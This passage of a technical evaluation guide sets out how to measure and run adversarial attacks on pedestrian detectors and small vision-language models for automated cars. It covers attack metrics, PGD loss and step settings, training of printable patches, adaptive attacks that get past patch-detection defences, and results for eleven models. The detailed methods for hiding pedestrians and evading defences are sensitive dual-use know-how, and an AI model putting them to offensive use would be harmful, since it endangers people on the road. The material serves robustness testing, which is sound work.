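A patch on the chest covers part of the person, so some detections would fail whatever was printed on it. Liang and colleagues remove this effect with the plain grey square mentioned earlier, which has the same size and position as the adversarial patch. Let G be the set of pedestrians whom the detector still finds behind the grey square. For each pedestrian i in G, let fᵢ be 1 if no person box reaches an IoU of 0.5 once the adversarial pattern replaces the grey, and 0 otherwise. The conditional attack success rate is

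cASR = (1/|G|) × Σ fᵢ

where |G| is the number of pedestrians in G. Their images contained exactly one person each, so they could count images. On a street scene, the evaluator has to match and count each pedestrian separately.

They then divide the losses into three kinds:

- **Omission:** the detector returns no person box.
- **Substitution:** it puts a box on the patch, with an IoU of at least 0.5 between the two.
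- **Displacement:** it returns a box that matches neither the person nor the patch.

The three rates add up to the conditional rate. A displaced box can still overlap the person, as long as the IoU stays below 0.5. Because only person boxes count, a pedestrian relabelled as a cyclist counts as an omission, even if the cyclist box fits perfectly. An evaluation of classification should list relabelled pedestrians as a fourth category.

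Liang and colleagues disagree sharply with Cao and colleagues about substitution. A patch on the chest lies inside the person's true box, so any box on the patch overlaps the person and PASR counts the attack as a failure. Liang and colleagues consider substitution arguably the worst outcome, because the car receives a confident box of the wrong size. If a person 100 pixels tall wears a 20-pixel patch, a car that judges distance by height would place someone 10 metres away at 50 metres. A car that measures distance with a laser sensor would get the distance right. The answer therefore depends on the car, which is another reason to report the kinds separately.

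Suppose a test set contains 200 pedestrians. The detector finds 190 on clean images, 180 of those 190 with a grey patch, and 90 of those 180 with the adversarial patch. With the adversarial patch, it also misses all 20 people it missed with the grey patch.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean miss rate | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Miss rate with grey patch | 20 of 200 | 10% |
| Attacked miss rate | 110 of 200 | 55% |
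| ASR | 100 of 190 | 52.6% |
| Conditional rate | 90 of 180 | 50% |
| Conditional rate, excluding people with an overlapping person box | 60 of 180 | 33% |

The attack success rate (ASR) of 52.6% includes ten people whom a plain grey square would also have hidden. The last row assumes that 30 of the 90 lost pedestrians still have a person box overlapping them. If the car responds to those 30 boxes, the safety-relevant loss is 33%; otherwise it remains 50%.

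A simpler correction subtracts one miss rate from another. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) tests patches on road signs and everyday objects, and defines "attack gain" as the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. In the example this gives 55 − 5 = 50 percentage points. Subtracting the grey-patch miss rate instead gives 45. Subtraction understates the effect of the pattern when the grey patch alone already hides many people. If the grey patch hid 100 of the 200 people and the adversarial patch hid all 200, the difference would be 50 points, but the conditional rate would be 100%, because the pattern hid everyone the detector still found with the grey patch.

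Yuan and Zhang's way of reporting is worth copying whichever correction the evaluator uses. They calculate their figures separately for ranges of distance and viewing angle, because a single average can hide the effect of a patch that works only close up and straight ahead.

The conditional rate leaves out everyone the detector misses behind the grey patch, so a weak detector is judged only on the pedestrians it finds easiest. In Liang and colleagues' study, this filter left one model with just 305 of 999 street images. An evaluation needs both the conditional rate, which measures the pattern's effect, and the attacked miss rate, which measures how many people the car fails to see.

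### Fixing the confidence threshold before the attack

All of these figures except AP and LAMR depend on the confidence threshold, both on clean images and under attack. For Grounding DINO Tiny, Liang and colleagues' conditional rate rises from 4.5% at a threshold of 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. Choosing the threshold after the attack test would misrepresent how the car operates, because the car cannot detect an attack and switch to the threshold that works best against it.

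Feifel and colleagues propose the setting described earlier, where a detector misses the fewest clearly visible pedestrians close to the car, as an upper bound on the threshold. "Close" means within the car's braking distance, and they call these pedestrians the foreground. Their braking distance is

d = 2 m + 4 m + v²/(2μg) + v·t

where v is the car's speed, μ the friction between tyres and road, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the processing time. The 2 metres are a safety margin, and the 4 metres are the distance from the car's rear axle to its front. At 30 km/h, with μ = 0.3 and t = 0.4 seconds, the last two terms round up to 12 and 4 metres, so d is 22 metres. A pedestrian at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their images. At 30 miles per hour, the top speed in the model statement of scope, the same formula gives 43 metres, and the foreground has to include people about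 half as tall in the image.

As a formula, the upper bound is

c* = arg min MR_F(c)

Here MR_F(c) is the miss rate among foreground pedestrians at threshold c. Only raising the threshold above c* can cause new foreground misses. Of the 44 detectors, 7 missed at least one foreground pedestrian even at a threshold of 0.01, but none missed more than one of the 348 (0.29%) at c*.

That result comes from clean images and leaves no margin for an attack. If a foreground pedestrian's score is just above c*, the detector will miss that pedestrian when the pattern lowers the score slightly. A developer can choose a lower threshold to gain some margin, but this produces more false alarms. The evaluator should therefore treat c* as the maximum threshold, confirm that the false-alarm rate at the chosen threshold is acceptable for the car, and record the threshold in the test plan.

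The same study shows why a benchmark score is a poor basis for choosing a detector. Benchmarks usually calculate LAMR on a "reasonable" subset of pedestrians, selected by their height in pixels and how much of them is visible. This subset consists largely of people in the background and can leave out somebody standing right in front of the car. Feifel and colleagues' filtered log-average miss rate uses the same formula but counts misses only within one category, such as the foreground. One version also sets the nine thresholds by ghost detections instead of all false positives. Of four network designs, the one ranked second by standard LAMR (10.5%) ranked last by this version for the foreground (2.8%). The filtered rate helps in choosing a design, but because it still averages over nine thresholds, it does not replace a miss rate measured at the detector setting used in the car.

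### Weighting pedestrians by collision risk

Braking distance is a simple way to choose which pedestrians to count, but it ignores where they are going, so other researchers also account for movement. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) ranks objects by collision risk and reports recall separately for each rank, starting with objects in imminent danger of collision.

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, calculate a time to collision for each pedestrian. They work out every place that the pedestrian and the car could each reach, and take the earliest moment at which the two areas meet. A pedestrian is critical if that moment is less than 1.7 seconds away and the distance is under 20 metres. They also give each pedestrian a criticality score between 0 and 1:

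κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3, with κ_d = 1 − (d/d_max)² and κ_c = 1 − (TTC/TTC_max)²

Here d is the distance, TTC is the time to collision, and d_max and TTC_max are the limits beyond which a pedestrian no longer matters to the car. With limits of 40 metres and 4 seconds, chosen here for illustration, a pedestrian 30 metres away with a time to collision of 2 seconds has a κ_d of 0.44, a κ_c of 0.75 and a κ of 0.65.

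Only 159 pedestrians in Lyssenko and colleagues' validation images, about 2%, were critical. An attack that hid all of them would lower overall recall by about two percentage points, which a reader could easily dismiss as noise. When the researchers used κ to make one detector, FCOS, focus on critical pedestrians during training, its recall for them rose from 91.8% to 95.0%, which means it missed about 8 instead of 13. The gain is uncertain with so few critical pedestrians, but AP over all pedestrians did not reflect it, falling slightly from 47.6% to 47.4%. *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems* (2022), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that two networks with comparable performance differed significantly in the number of critical situations they produced.

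Gamerdinger and colleagues calculate a single safety score. They multiply each object's criticality by the severity of a possible collision, which for a pedestrian depends on the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. They give the worst case 16 times the ordinary weight and the second worst 4 times, to keep many good detections from masking one dangerous miss. At a simulated junction where the detector missed a car approaching from the left, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles converged. The F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

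The example is a good argument for weighting by risk, but a single score is hard to use as an acceptance value. Nobody can say how many missed pedestrians a score of 0.6 permits, and another team could choose weights other than 16 and 4. Recall for a defined critical group is easier to check, but it requires the position and speed of each pedestrian, which a collection of photographs does not contain. Where these are missing, the evaluator can use braking distance instead. In Lyssenko and colleagues' training experiments, distance alone worked about as well as the combined score for one of the two detectors.

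### A minimum set of figures

The evaluator should calculate every figure below at the same confidence threshold and give the counts behind each percentage, so that others can work out its uncertainty.

| Figure to report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold and false positives per image, clean and attacked | Shows that the developer did not buy a low miss rate with false alarms that would make the car undrivable |
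| Clean, grey-patch and attacked miss rates over all labelled pedestrians | Keeps everyone in the count, including people the detector misses without an attack |
| Conditional attack success rate | Separates the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body |
| Losses by kind: no box, wrong class, box on the patch, box elsewhere | Shows whether the classifier failed and what the rest of the car receives |
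| Number of lost pedestrians who still have an overlapping person box | Lets the developer argue that the car would brake for them, and lets others reject that argument |
| All of the above for pedestrians within braking distance or at critical risk | Prevents distant pedestrians from hiding losses in front of the car |

AP for the pedestrian class is worth adding for comparison with published results. The acceptance value should apply to the miss rate under attack among pedestrians within braking distance or at critical risk, because an undetected pedestrian is in the same danger whether the cause is the adversarial pattern, the cloth or a detector that was already weak.

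## Running the attacks so that the result can be trusted

An attacked miss rate depends on the skill of the attack as well as on the detector. The evaluator wants to know how many pedestrians the detector would miss under the most harmful change within the attack budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write this kind of worst case as

E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], with the maximum over all x′ for which D(x, x′) ≤ ε

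Here f is the model, x a clean image, y its correct labels and x′ the changed image. L is a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and D measures the size of the change. Computing the maximum exactly is usually infeasible. At ε = 4/255, each of the 12,000 values in a box of 40 by 100 pixels can take nine levels, giving 9^12,000 combinations.

The tester searches for a change that makes the detector miss a pedestrian. A success proves that the detector can miss that pedestrian, but after a failure a better search might still succeed. The measured miss rate is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case, and a weak attack makes a weak detector look strong. A certificate gives an upper bound. The gap between the measured rate and the worst case can be very large. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, repeated published tests of defended image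 classifiers. One classifier still labelled 48% of images correctly after a 10-step attack, but none after 100 steps.

### A pixel attack, step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard search for whole-image attacks. It takes many small steps in the direction given by the gradient and corrects any step that leaves the budget.

The tester first needs a loss to reduce. For one pedestrian, let C be the set of proposals whose IoU with the true box is at least 0.3. Let z_k be the pedestrian score of proposal k before the logistic function (the raw score), and let z_c be the raw score at the confidence threshold (0 for a threshold of 0.5). A suitable loss is

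L(x′) = Σ max(0, z_k(x′) − z_c), summed over all k in C

The loss reaches zero when no proposal covering the person exceeds the threshold. If three proposals cover a pedestrian with raw scores of 1.4, 0.9 and 0.2 (final scores of 0.80, 0.71 and 0.55), the loss is the sum of the raw scores, 2.5. Boxes can move during the attack, so the tester reselects C at every step, using an overlap limit below the 0.5 needed for a match.

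An attack on the reported box alone would stall. Duplicate removal keeps the box scoring 0.80 and deletes the other two. Deletion is a yes-or-no decision, so a slight change in a deleted box's score doesn't affect the output, and the attack receives a gradient only for the top box. Once that box's score drops below 0.71, duplicate removal keeps the next box instead, and the detector still reports the pedestrian. Xu, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?*, call this detection regeneration. They count a person as hidden only if no person box with an IoU of 0.5 remains after the complete detector has run.

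Other losses work on the proposals too. *Fluently Lying* (2026) adds up the confidence of every output cell in the image. It is safer to attack raw scores than final ones, because the logistic function is almost flat near 0 and 1 and the gradient can vanish there. For this kind of reason, one classifier that Pintor and colleagues tested seemed to resist attack on 95% of images. When they attacked its raw scores, the figure fell to 1%.

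Each step then updates the image:

x_{t+1} = Π [ x_t − α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ]

The gradient ∇L has one entry for every pixel value, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each entry. The step size is α, and the projection Π brings the image back within the budget. For an L∞ budget, Π clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid colour range. With ε = 4/255 and α = 1/255, a pixel value of 100 can move between 96 and 104. A fifth step down would take it to 95, so the projection resets it to 96. For an L2 budget, Π multiplies the whole change δ by min(1, ε/‖δ‖₂).

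The steps must be large and numerous enough to use the budget. *Fluently Lying* uses 10 steps of ε/4, enough to cover 2.5 times the distance from the original value to the limit, and checks the result with up to 100 steps. Xu and colleagues allowed 500 steps, with an L2 budget of 2.0 and a step size of 0.005. If each step has that length, the attack needs at least 400 steps to reach the limit. Carlini, in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, advises starting with 1,000 steps, because any realistic attacker who could compute 100 could also compute 1,000.

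A single run can get stuck, so the tester repeats the attack from random starting points within the budget and counts the pedestrian as hidden if any run succeeds. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) shows how far measured accuracy can fall when an attack is tuned and repeated. A defended classifier had a published accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the step size reduced it to 26%, and three attempts per image with 250 steps reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5%, and repeating that attack lowered it to 0%.

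A run should stop as soon as the complete detector misses the pedestrian or the loss has settled. Pintor and colleagues keep the lowest loss found so far and treat a run as unfinished if that figure fell in the last ten steps by at least 1% of its total range. For example, if the lowest loss has fallen by 1.9 in total, from 2.5 to 0.6, and 0.1 of that fall came in the last ten steps, the run needs more steps, because 0.1 is about 5% of 1.9.

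The software must also return the best image the attack found, which may not be the last one. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model.

### Training a patch

PGD can change each test image differently, but a jacket has the same pattern in every frame. The tester therefore trains one pattern on many images and measures its effect on others. Liang and colleagues trained theirs on 1,324 images and tested it on 331 others of the same kind.

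Their procedure starts with a pattern of 160 by 160 pixels. For each training image, the program shrinks the pattern to half the shorter side of the person's box, pastes it at the centre, rotates it by a random angle of up to 20 degrees either way, and changes its brightness by up to 10%. It then runs the detector, calculates the loss and passes the gradient back through the pasting step to the pattern. Averaging over these random changes is called expectation over transformation. The program goes through the training set 500 times, with a separate pattern for each model.

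With P for the pattern and t for a random change, the tester looks for

P* = arg min E[ L_s(x, t(P)) ] + λ₁ L_nps + λ₂ L_tv

The suppression term L_s is the highest person score among all proposals. The other two terms make the pattern easier to print:

L_nps = (1/|P|) × Σ min (p − q)², summed over the pixels p in P, with the minimum over the printable colours q

L_tv = (1/N) × Σ ( |p_{i,j} − p_{i+1,j}| + |p_{i,j} − p_{i,j+1}| )

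The printability term L_nps measures how far each pixel is from the nearest colour a printer can produce. If a pixel has a red value of 0.9 and the nearest printable colour has a red value of 0.8 and the same green and blue, the pixel adds 0.01 to the sum. The smoothness term L_tv is the average difference between neighbouring pixels, where N is the number of differences. L_tv is 0 for plain cloth and 1 for a black-and-white checkerboard with squares of one pixel. Liang and colleagues gave both terms a weight of 0.01 so that the terms would not weaken the attack much. A tester who wants the digital worst case can set both weights to zero.

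The range of random changes determines where the pattern works. A rotation of 20 degrees covers someone who leans sideways but not someone who turns around, so a test of the jacket in the earlier scope statement needs a wider range, including folds in the cloth and views from behind. Size also matters because on a person 40 pixels wide, the 160-pixel pattern shrinks to 20 pixels and loses detail finer than about eight pattern pixels. According to *AdROD* (2026), one attack on road signs drew the sign's size from a uniform distribution, while another used sizes recorded on real drives. Recorded sizes are better for a crossing because they match what the camera will capture.

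The suppression term also deserves care. Cao and colleagues argue that lowering scores alone leaves room for boxes with a poorer fit and a moderate score. When they lowered only the IoU, it settled at around 0.6 and the person remained detectable. They therefore take the ten highest-scoring proposals and reduce the largest product

o_k × s_k × IoU(b_k, b)

where o_k is the score for containing any object, s_k the person score, b_k the proposed box and b the box of the largest person in the image. They also padded half of the training images to 1,920 by 1,920 pixels, so that people took up as little of the frame as they do in street scenes. With both changes, a patch trained on YOLO v2 completely hid at least one person in 47.5% of images given to Faster R-CNN, compared with 26.0% for the earlier T-SEA patch. A tester who had tried only the T-SEA patch would have reported little more than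 half of the danger.

### Signs of a faulty test

Some results cannot occur if the attack works properly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists the first five of these results in the table, and Pintor and colleagues add the last.

| Sign | Why it points to a fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many small steps hide no more pedestrians than one large step | An attack that can correct its course should do better | Step size, number of steps, gradient |
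| The detector still finds some pedestrians at a very large budget | At ε = 1 the attacker can turn the whole image grey | Loss, zero gradients |
| A larger budget hides no more pedestrians | It allows every change that the smaller budget allows | Step size, projection |
| Transferred or query attacks beat the white-box attack | A white-box attacker could use the same images | Parts of the detector that block the gradient |
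| Random noise of the same size hides as many | Noise uses no knowledge of the detector | Gradient, loss |
| The attack succeeds at one step but returns an image that fails | The software has discarded a success | Code that selects the final image |

The first sign is ambiguous, because an attack that hides no more pedestrians in 1,000 steps than in 100 may have finished its search by step 100. The result is suspicious if one step hides just as many or if the attack also stalls at a huge budget.

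Random noise is also a useful check for patches and takes little effort. If an optimised patch hides hardly more people than a patch of random noise, the optimisation has added almost nothing, and a low success rate is poor evidence that the detector is robust. A grey patch instead isolates the effect of covering the body.

Pintor and colleagues turned such signs into automatic checks and applied them to six published classifiers that seemed robust. In every case, an attack with no limit on the change failed on at least two of the ten images they tried, so the published accuracy under attack may be too high. Passing the checks does not prove that the accuracy is right. One classifier, trained on attacked images, passed them all at 48% accuracy, and a stronger attack could still lower that figure. These were all image classifiers. Detectors also select proposals and remove duplicates, so the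 gradient can vanish at more steps.

### Attacking the defence as well

A defended detector has extra parts, such as a filter that finds patches and blanks them out before the image reaches the network. An attack designed for the undefended detector may fail only because it was not designed to get past the filter. An adaptive attack is designed against the whole defence. Carlini and colleagues consider a test without an adaptive attack to be of very limited use, because researchers tuned the standard attacks and their default settings against older defences.

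They also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A developer may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. New random numbers drawn for each image qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

To build an adaptive attack, the tester looks for whatever stops the gradient and works around it. Some defences contain a step that has no useful gradient, such as JPEG compression. If the step g changes the image only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can run it normally in the forward direction and pretend on the way back that it did nothing:

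∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x)

Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation. Pintor and colleagues applied it to a classifier protected by JPEG compression. The protected classifier was 74% accurate on images designed using the unprotected one, but only about 1% accurate under the adaptive attack.

When a defence uses randomness, the gradient from one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Combined with taking more steps and keeping the best image, this averaging reduced accuracy from 32% to 0% against a defence that randomly transformed each image. If the defence raises an alarm on suspicious images, the attacker adds the alarm's score to the loss so that the search avoids triggering it.

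The same approach works against patch defences for person detectors. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven of them. One, LGS, looks for abrupt changes between pixels, and an attacker can evade it by making the patch smoother. SAC, which locates patches with a segmentation network, was also easy to bypass. PAD held up much better, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its large, complex segmentation model, which makes the gradient hard to optimise.

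That explanation should worry an evaluator, because Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on gradients that were hard to follow, and they broke six of the seven completely. PAD's result may therefore reflect the difficulty of searching for an effective patch. The argument for two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, is stronger. They look for properties that make a patch effective, such as excessive activation inside the network, so a patch that avoids those properties loses much of its strength.

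Testers who skip the adaptive attack can miss a simple error. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes how correcting one line of code broke a defence called Sabre. Sabre's developers said they had left attacks designed against it to future work and had considered random noise and gradient-free attacks outside their threat model.

### Combining several attacks

Different attacks make a detector miss different pedestrians. Suppose a detector finds 200 pedestrians in clean images. Attack A makes it miss 80 of them (40%), and attack B makes it miss 70 (35%).

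| | Hidden by B | Found despite B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden by A | 46 | 34 | 80 |
| Found despite A | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

At least one attack hides 46 + 34 + 24 = 104 people, or 52%. Reporting the average of the two attacks would give 37.5%, and reporting the stronger one would give 40%. Both figures understate the loss, because an attacker who can try both attacks on an image will use whichever succeeds. The combined rate is

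(1/n) × Σ max(m_{i,A}, m_{i,B})

where n is the number of pedestrians and m_{i,A} is 1 if attack A hides pedestrian i and 0 otherwise. With more attacks, the maximum covers all of them.

An average over attacks can hide a serious weakness. With PAD protecting the CenterNet detector, Zheng and colleagues measured an AP for people of 69.0% averaged over the attacks, but 41.0% under the worst one. The 41.0% was measured with the same attack applied to everyone, so choosing the worst attack for each person could lower it further.

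For clothing, the combined rate of 52% may overstate the attack's success. If A and B are two jacket patterns, someone who wears the same jacket everywhere gets 40% at best. The evaluator should report both numbers and use 52% as the cautious one, since a wearer who knows where the car will pass could choose the pattern that works there. For pixel attacks, 52% is the better estimate because the attacker can choose again for every image.

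Adding attacks to a test helps most when they differ from each other. *LipSSD* (2026) tests its detectors with PGD against the classification loss and, separately, against the loss for box position. It also uses an attack on many proposals at once and a family of attacks that make the detector miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there. Ten runs of PGD with slightly different settings would cover much less than this set does.

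### Miss rate against budget

A test at one budget ε gives only one point on the curve of miss rate against ε. The table shows the miss rates of three invented detectors under attack as ε grows.

| ε | Detector D | Detector E | Detector F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| 2/255 | 17% | 16% | 12% |
| 4/255 | 55% | 31% | 20% |
| 8/255 | 92% | 64% | 22% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 24% |

The tester plots the attacked miss rate against ε, with the clean miss rate at ε = 0. Detectors D and E have similar miss rates at 2/255, but at 4/255 D misses far more people, so an attacker slightly stronger than the tester assumed would do much more damage to D. Detector F has the lowest miss rate at every attacked budget, but its curve levels off at 24%, even though an attacker at ε = 1 can erase the whole scene. The attack on F has therefore stalled, and none of its attacked miss rates is evidence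 of robustness.

The curve also shows the median of the smallest changes this attack needs to hide a pedestrian. For E, this median is between 4/255 and 8/255, where it loses half of its pedestrians. Carlini and colleagues mention this median as another common definition of robustness.

The ranking of real detectors can also reverse under attack. *LipSSD* limits how quickly a detector's output can change with its input. Detectors limited this way scored worse than the standard detector on clean images but better under attack, even at small attack budgets.

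For pixel attacks, the true curve cannot fall as ε grows. If the tester hides a pedestrian at 2/255, the same altered image also counts as a success at 4/255, and a person missed on the clean image counts as missed at every budget. This rule is less strict for patch size. Liang and colleagues tested patches from a quarter of the shorter side of the person's box up to its full length, and success generally rose with size but sometimes fell. A larger patch cannot always imitate a smaller one, because it covers clothing that the smaller one leaves visible. The conditional success rate in Liang et al. also counts different people at each size, since a larger grey patch hides more of them.

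### Which pedestrians are harder to hide

Xu and colleagues asked whether a tester can predict how hard an attack will be before running it. Their estimate starts from how far a person's score s lies above the confidence threshold c:

g = ln s − ln c

They then calculate how steeply this margin falls in the direction that reduces it fastest (the slope b), and how much the slope bends (the curvature κ). The estimated change needed to hide the person is

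r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

For a score of 0.80 and a threshold of 0.5, the margin g is ln(0.80/0.5) = 0.47. If the margin falls in a straight line with slope b = 0.5, the estimated perturbation size r needed to reach the threshold is 0.47/0.5 = 0.94. With a curvature of 0.2, the margin falls more slowly as the perturbation grows, and r rises to about 1.25. Each estimate needs one gradient and one similar calculation, so it takes far less computation than a 500-step attack.

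Xu and colleagues compared the estimate with the number of steps that two attacks needed against YOLOv8s, a small conventional detector. A rank correlation of 1 means that the estimate and the attack put the images in the same order. For PGD, the rank correlation was 0.975 on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, and 0.922 on EventPed, which includes many night-time and partly hidden pedestrians. For TOG, an attack on the detector's object scores, it was 0.607 and 0.701. Of the fifth of images that were hardest for each attack, about 71% were the same for both attacks on BDD100K and 80% on EventPed. Chance would give 20% on either dataset. Difficulty therefore depends on both the image and the attack.

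If attacks A and B in the earlier example succeeded independently, together they would hide 61% of pedestrians. They actually hide 52%, so they tend to hide the same people. The pedestrians that neither attack hides may be harder for any attack to hide, or the two attacks may share a weakness.

The study covers one detector and one kind of whole-image attack. It counts an attack as successful once any person in the image disappears from the detector's output, so it ranks each image by the person who is easiest to hide. The evaluator has to calculate the estimate separately for the person directly in front of the car.

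The evidence on printed patches mainly concerns the effects of distance, angle and light. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 patterns at 3, 6 and 9 metres. AP rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew, so the patterns worked best close up. Even with defences running, AP was 30 to 50% lower within 30 degrees of a straight-on view than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks. Cao and colleagues also report that patches trained on low-resolution images work poorly on the small pedestrians in street scenes.

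These results do not show that distant pedestrians are safe. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 22 metres to stop by Feifel and colleagues' formula, but the photographs only cover distances up to 9 metres. A distant person's detection score may also start just above the threshold, so a pixel attack would only have to lower it slightly for the detector to miss them.

These findings are best used to decide which images get more attack steps. Giving difficult images more steps, while keeping the average number per image the same, raised PGD's success rate on BDD100K by 3.45 percentage points compared with giving every image an equal number. A tester can do the same, provided that the difficult images are still counted in the results.

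### A protocol that another team can repeat

The tester writes the following plan before the first attack. The numbers suit the crossing detector and may need changing for another one.

1. **Freeze the detector.** Record a checksum of the weights, the image size, the confidence threshold, the settings for duplicate removal and every software version. List the test images and number each labelled pedestrian.
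2. **Run the clean images three times.** *Fluently Lying* found that mAP on clean images varied by up to 0.03 between runs because of small differences in graphics-processor arithmetic. Compare each attack with the clean result from the same run.
3. **Run PGD on each pedestrian separately.** Use ε of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16/255, steps of ε/4, 1,000 steps and five random starts. Save every successful image with 8-bit colours and run the complete detector on the saved file, because rounding can undo a success.
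4. **Check for faults.** Compare the result with one large step, random noise, images transferred from two other detectors, and ε = 1. If any sign from the table appears, repair the attack and repeat step 3.
5. **Train the patches.** Use images that are not in the test set, at least five different starting patterns and two suppression losses. Include grey and random-noise patches as controls. Choose the strongest single pattern on a separate set of images before testing it.
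6. **Adapt the attack to every defence in the detector.** Write down which part might block the gradient and how the attack gets past it.
7. **Concentrate on the survivors.** Give pedestrians whom the detector still finds more steps, more random starts and a different attack. Stop when doubling the effort raises the attacked miss rate by less than one percentage point, and report that last increase.
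8. **Combine the results.** Take the worst result for each pedestrian at each budget, plot the curve, and report the strongest single patch separately.

The log should have one row for each combination of pedestrian, attack, budget and random start. Each row should include the random seed, the clean score, the lowest loss, the step of the first success, and the final boxes with their classes, scores and IoU. Rows for patch attacks should also include the training images, the loss weights, the range of random changes and the computing time. The team should keep the attacked images and patch files so that others can check each claimed success without repeating the search.

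A specification that software can execute prevents many misunderstandings. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025) presents such a framework, deckard, for experiments that others can reproduce and audit. A second team should first run the saved images and confirm the same misses, then repeat the attacks with new random seeds. If the second team's attacks hide more pedestrians, its higher miss rate replaces the original one, because both rates are lower bounds on the same worst case.

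## How far current detectors fall

In an October 2026 comparison, five of six detectors missed more than half of the people they would otherwise have found when each person wore a patch designed against that detector. Other studies from 2025 and 2026 report losses ranging from a few per cent of people to nearly all of them. Much of this spread comes from differences in the attack, the images and how researchers counted losses.

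### Eleven models under a worn patch

The October comparison, by Liang and colleagues, is the source of the conditional attack success rate. It covers three conventional detectors, three open-vocabulary detectors (which look for whatever a text prompt names) and five vision-language models. A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in text, here with the coordinates of a box. The five have between 1.3 and 3.1 billion weights, few enough to run on a small computer in a robot or vehicle.

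Liang and colleagues designed each patch with full access to the model's weights and applied it digitally, so the results do not show how much printing or a camera would weaken the patch. The test images each contained exactly one person and comprised 331 everyday photographs and 999 daytime street scenes that Waymo, a self-driving car company, recorded from moving vehicles. The researchers trained the patches only on everyday photographs, and an attacker who trained on street scenes might do better on those scenes.

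The conditional rate in the table again counts only people found behind a grey patch. "No box" is the part of that rate, in percentage points, where the model returned no person box.

| Model | Photographs: conditional rate | No box | Street: found without a patch | Street: conditional rate | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional detectors** | | | | | |
| YOLO11s | 78.3% | 72.8 | 74.5% | 86.1% | 81.5 |
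| YOLO26s | 65.3% | 62.2 | 75.5% | 38.7% | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9% | 53.5 | 65.8% | 80.4% | 61.2 |
| **Open-vocabulary detectors** | | | | | |
| YOLO-World | 18.2% | 15.6 | 75.2% | 25.3% | 22.4 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6% | 49.4 | 89.8% | 62.1% | 8.8 |
| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9% | 29.9 | 90.7% | 40.2% | 1.4 |
| **Vision-language models** | | | | | |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2% | 0.7 | 51.1% | 9.6% | 0.0 |
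| InternVL3-2B | 57.7% | 56.7 | 27.6% | 35.4% | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1% | 0.0 | 90.3% | 39.7% | 0.0 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2% | 53.4 | 86.7% | 15.4% | 8.9 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3% | 0.0 | 87.8% | 5.8% | 0.0 |

YOLO11s and YOLO26s have the same number of weights and find about the same share of street pedestrians when there is no patch. Under attack, one loses 86.1% of them and the other 38.7%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a result for one version of a detector holds for the next, even within the same family.

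MiniCPM-V 4.6's performance fell by only 9.6% on the street, but it had found just 366 of the 999 pedestrians behind the grey patch. YOLO11s did badly on both loss of performance and number of pedestrians found. It found only about a tenth of all the street pedestrians under attack, assuming the grey patch by itself hid few people.

The kind of failure depends largely on how a model produces its boxes. With a conventional detector, an attack that lowers the score removes the box. InternVL3-2B and PaliGemma 2-3B begin each answer with a marker that opens a box, and an attack can similarly remove the box by suppressing that marker. The other three vision-language models write coordinates as ordinary text whether or not they detect a person, so an attack can only move the box. On the street, 38.8 of Qwen3-VL-2B's 39.7 points were boxes on neither the person nor the patch. Grounding DINO Base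 also changed its behaviour there, with 18.0 points for boxes on the patch and 20.9 for boxes elsewhere.

A model that always writes a box has an advantage in a test where every image contains a person. At an empty crossing, the same behavior could produce constant false alarms, which this test could not reveal. The low rates also depend on the wording of the prompt. With the same patch, a different prompt raised MiniCPM-V 4.6's conditional rate on the photographs from 9.2% to 42.7% and lowered LFM2.5-VL-3B's from 14.3% to 1.3%.

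For detectors, the confidence threshold has a similar influence. The main results use a threshold of 0.5 for conventional detectors and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. Liang and colleagues also varied it on the everyday photographs:

| Confidence threshold | YOLO11s | YOLO26s | RT-DETRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 67.2% | 40.7% | 34.7% |
| 0.25 | 73.1% | 56.7% | 49.8% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 65.3% | 61.9% |
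| 0.7 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 68.6% |

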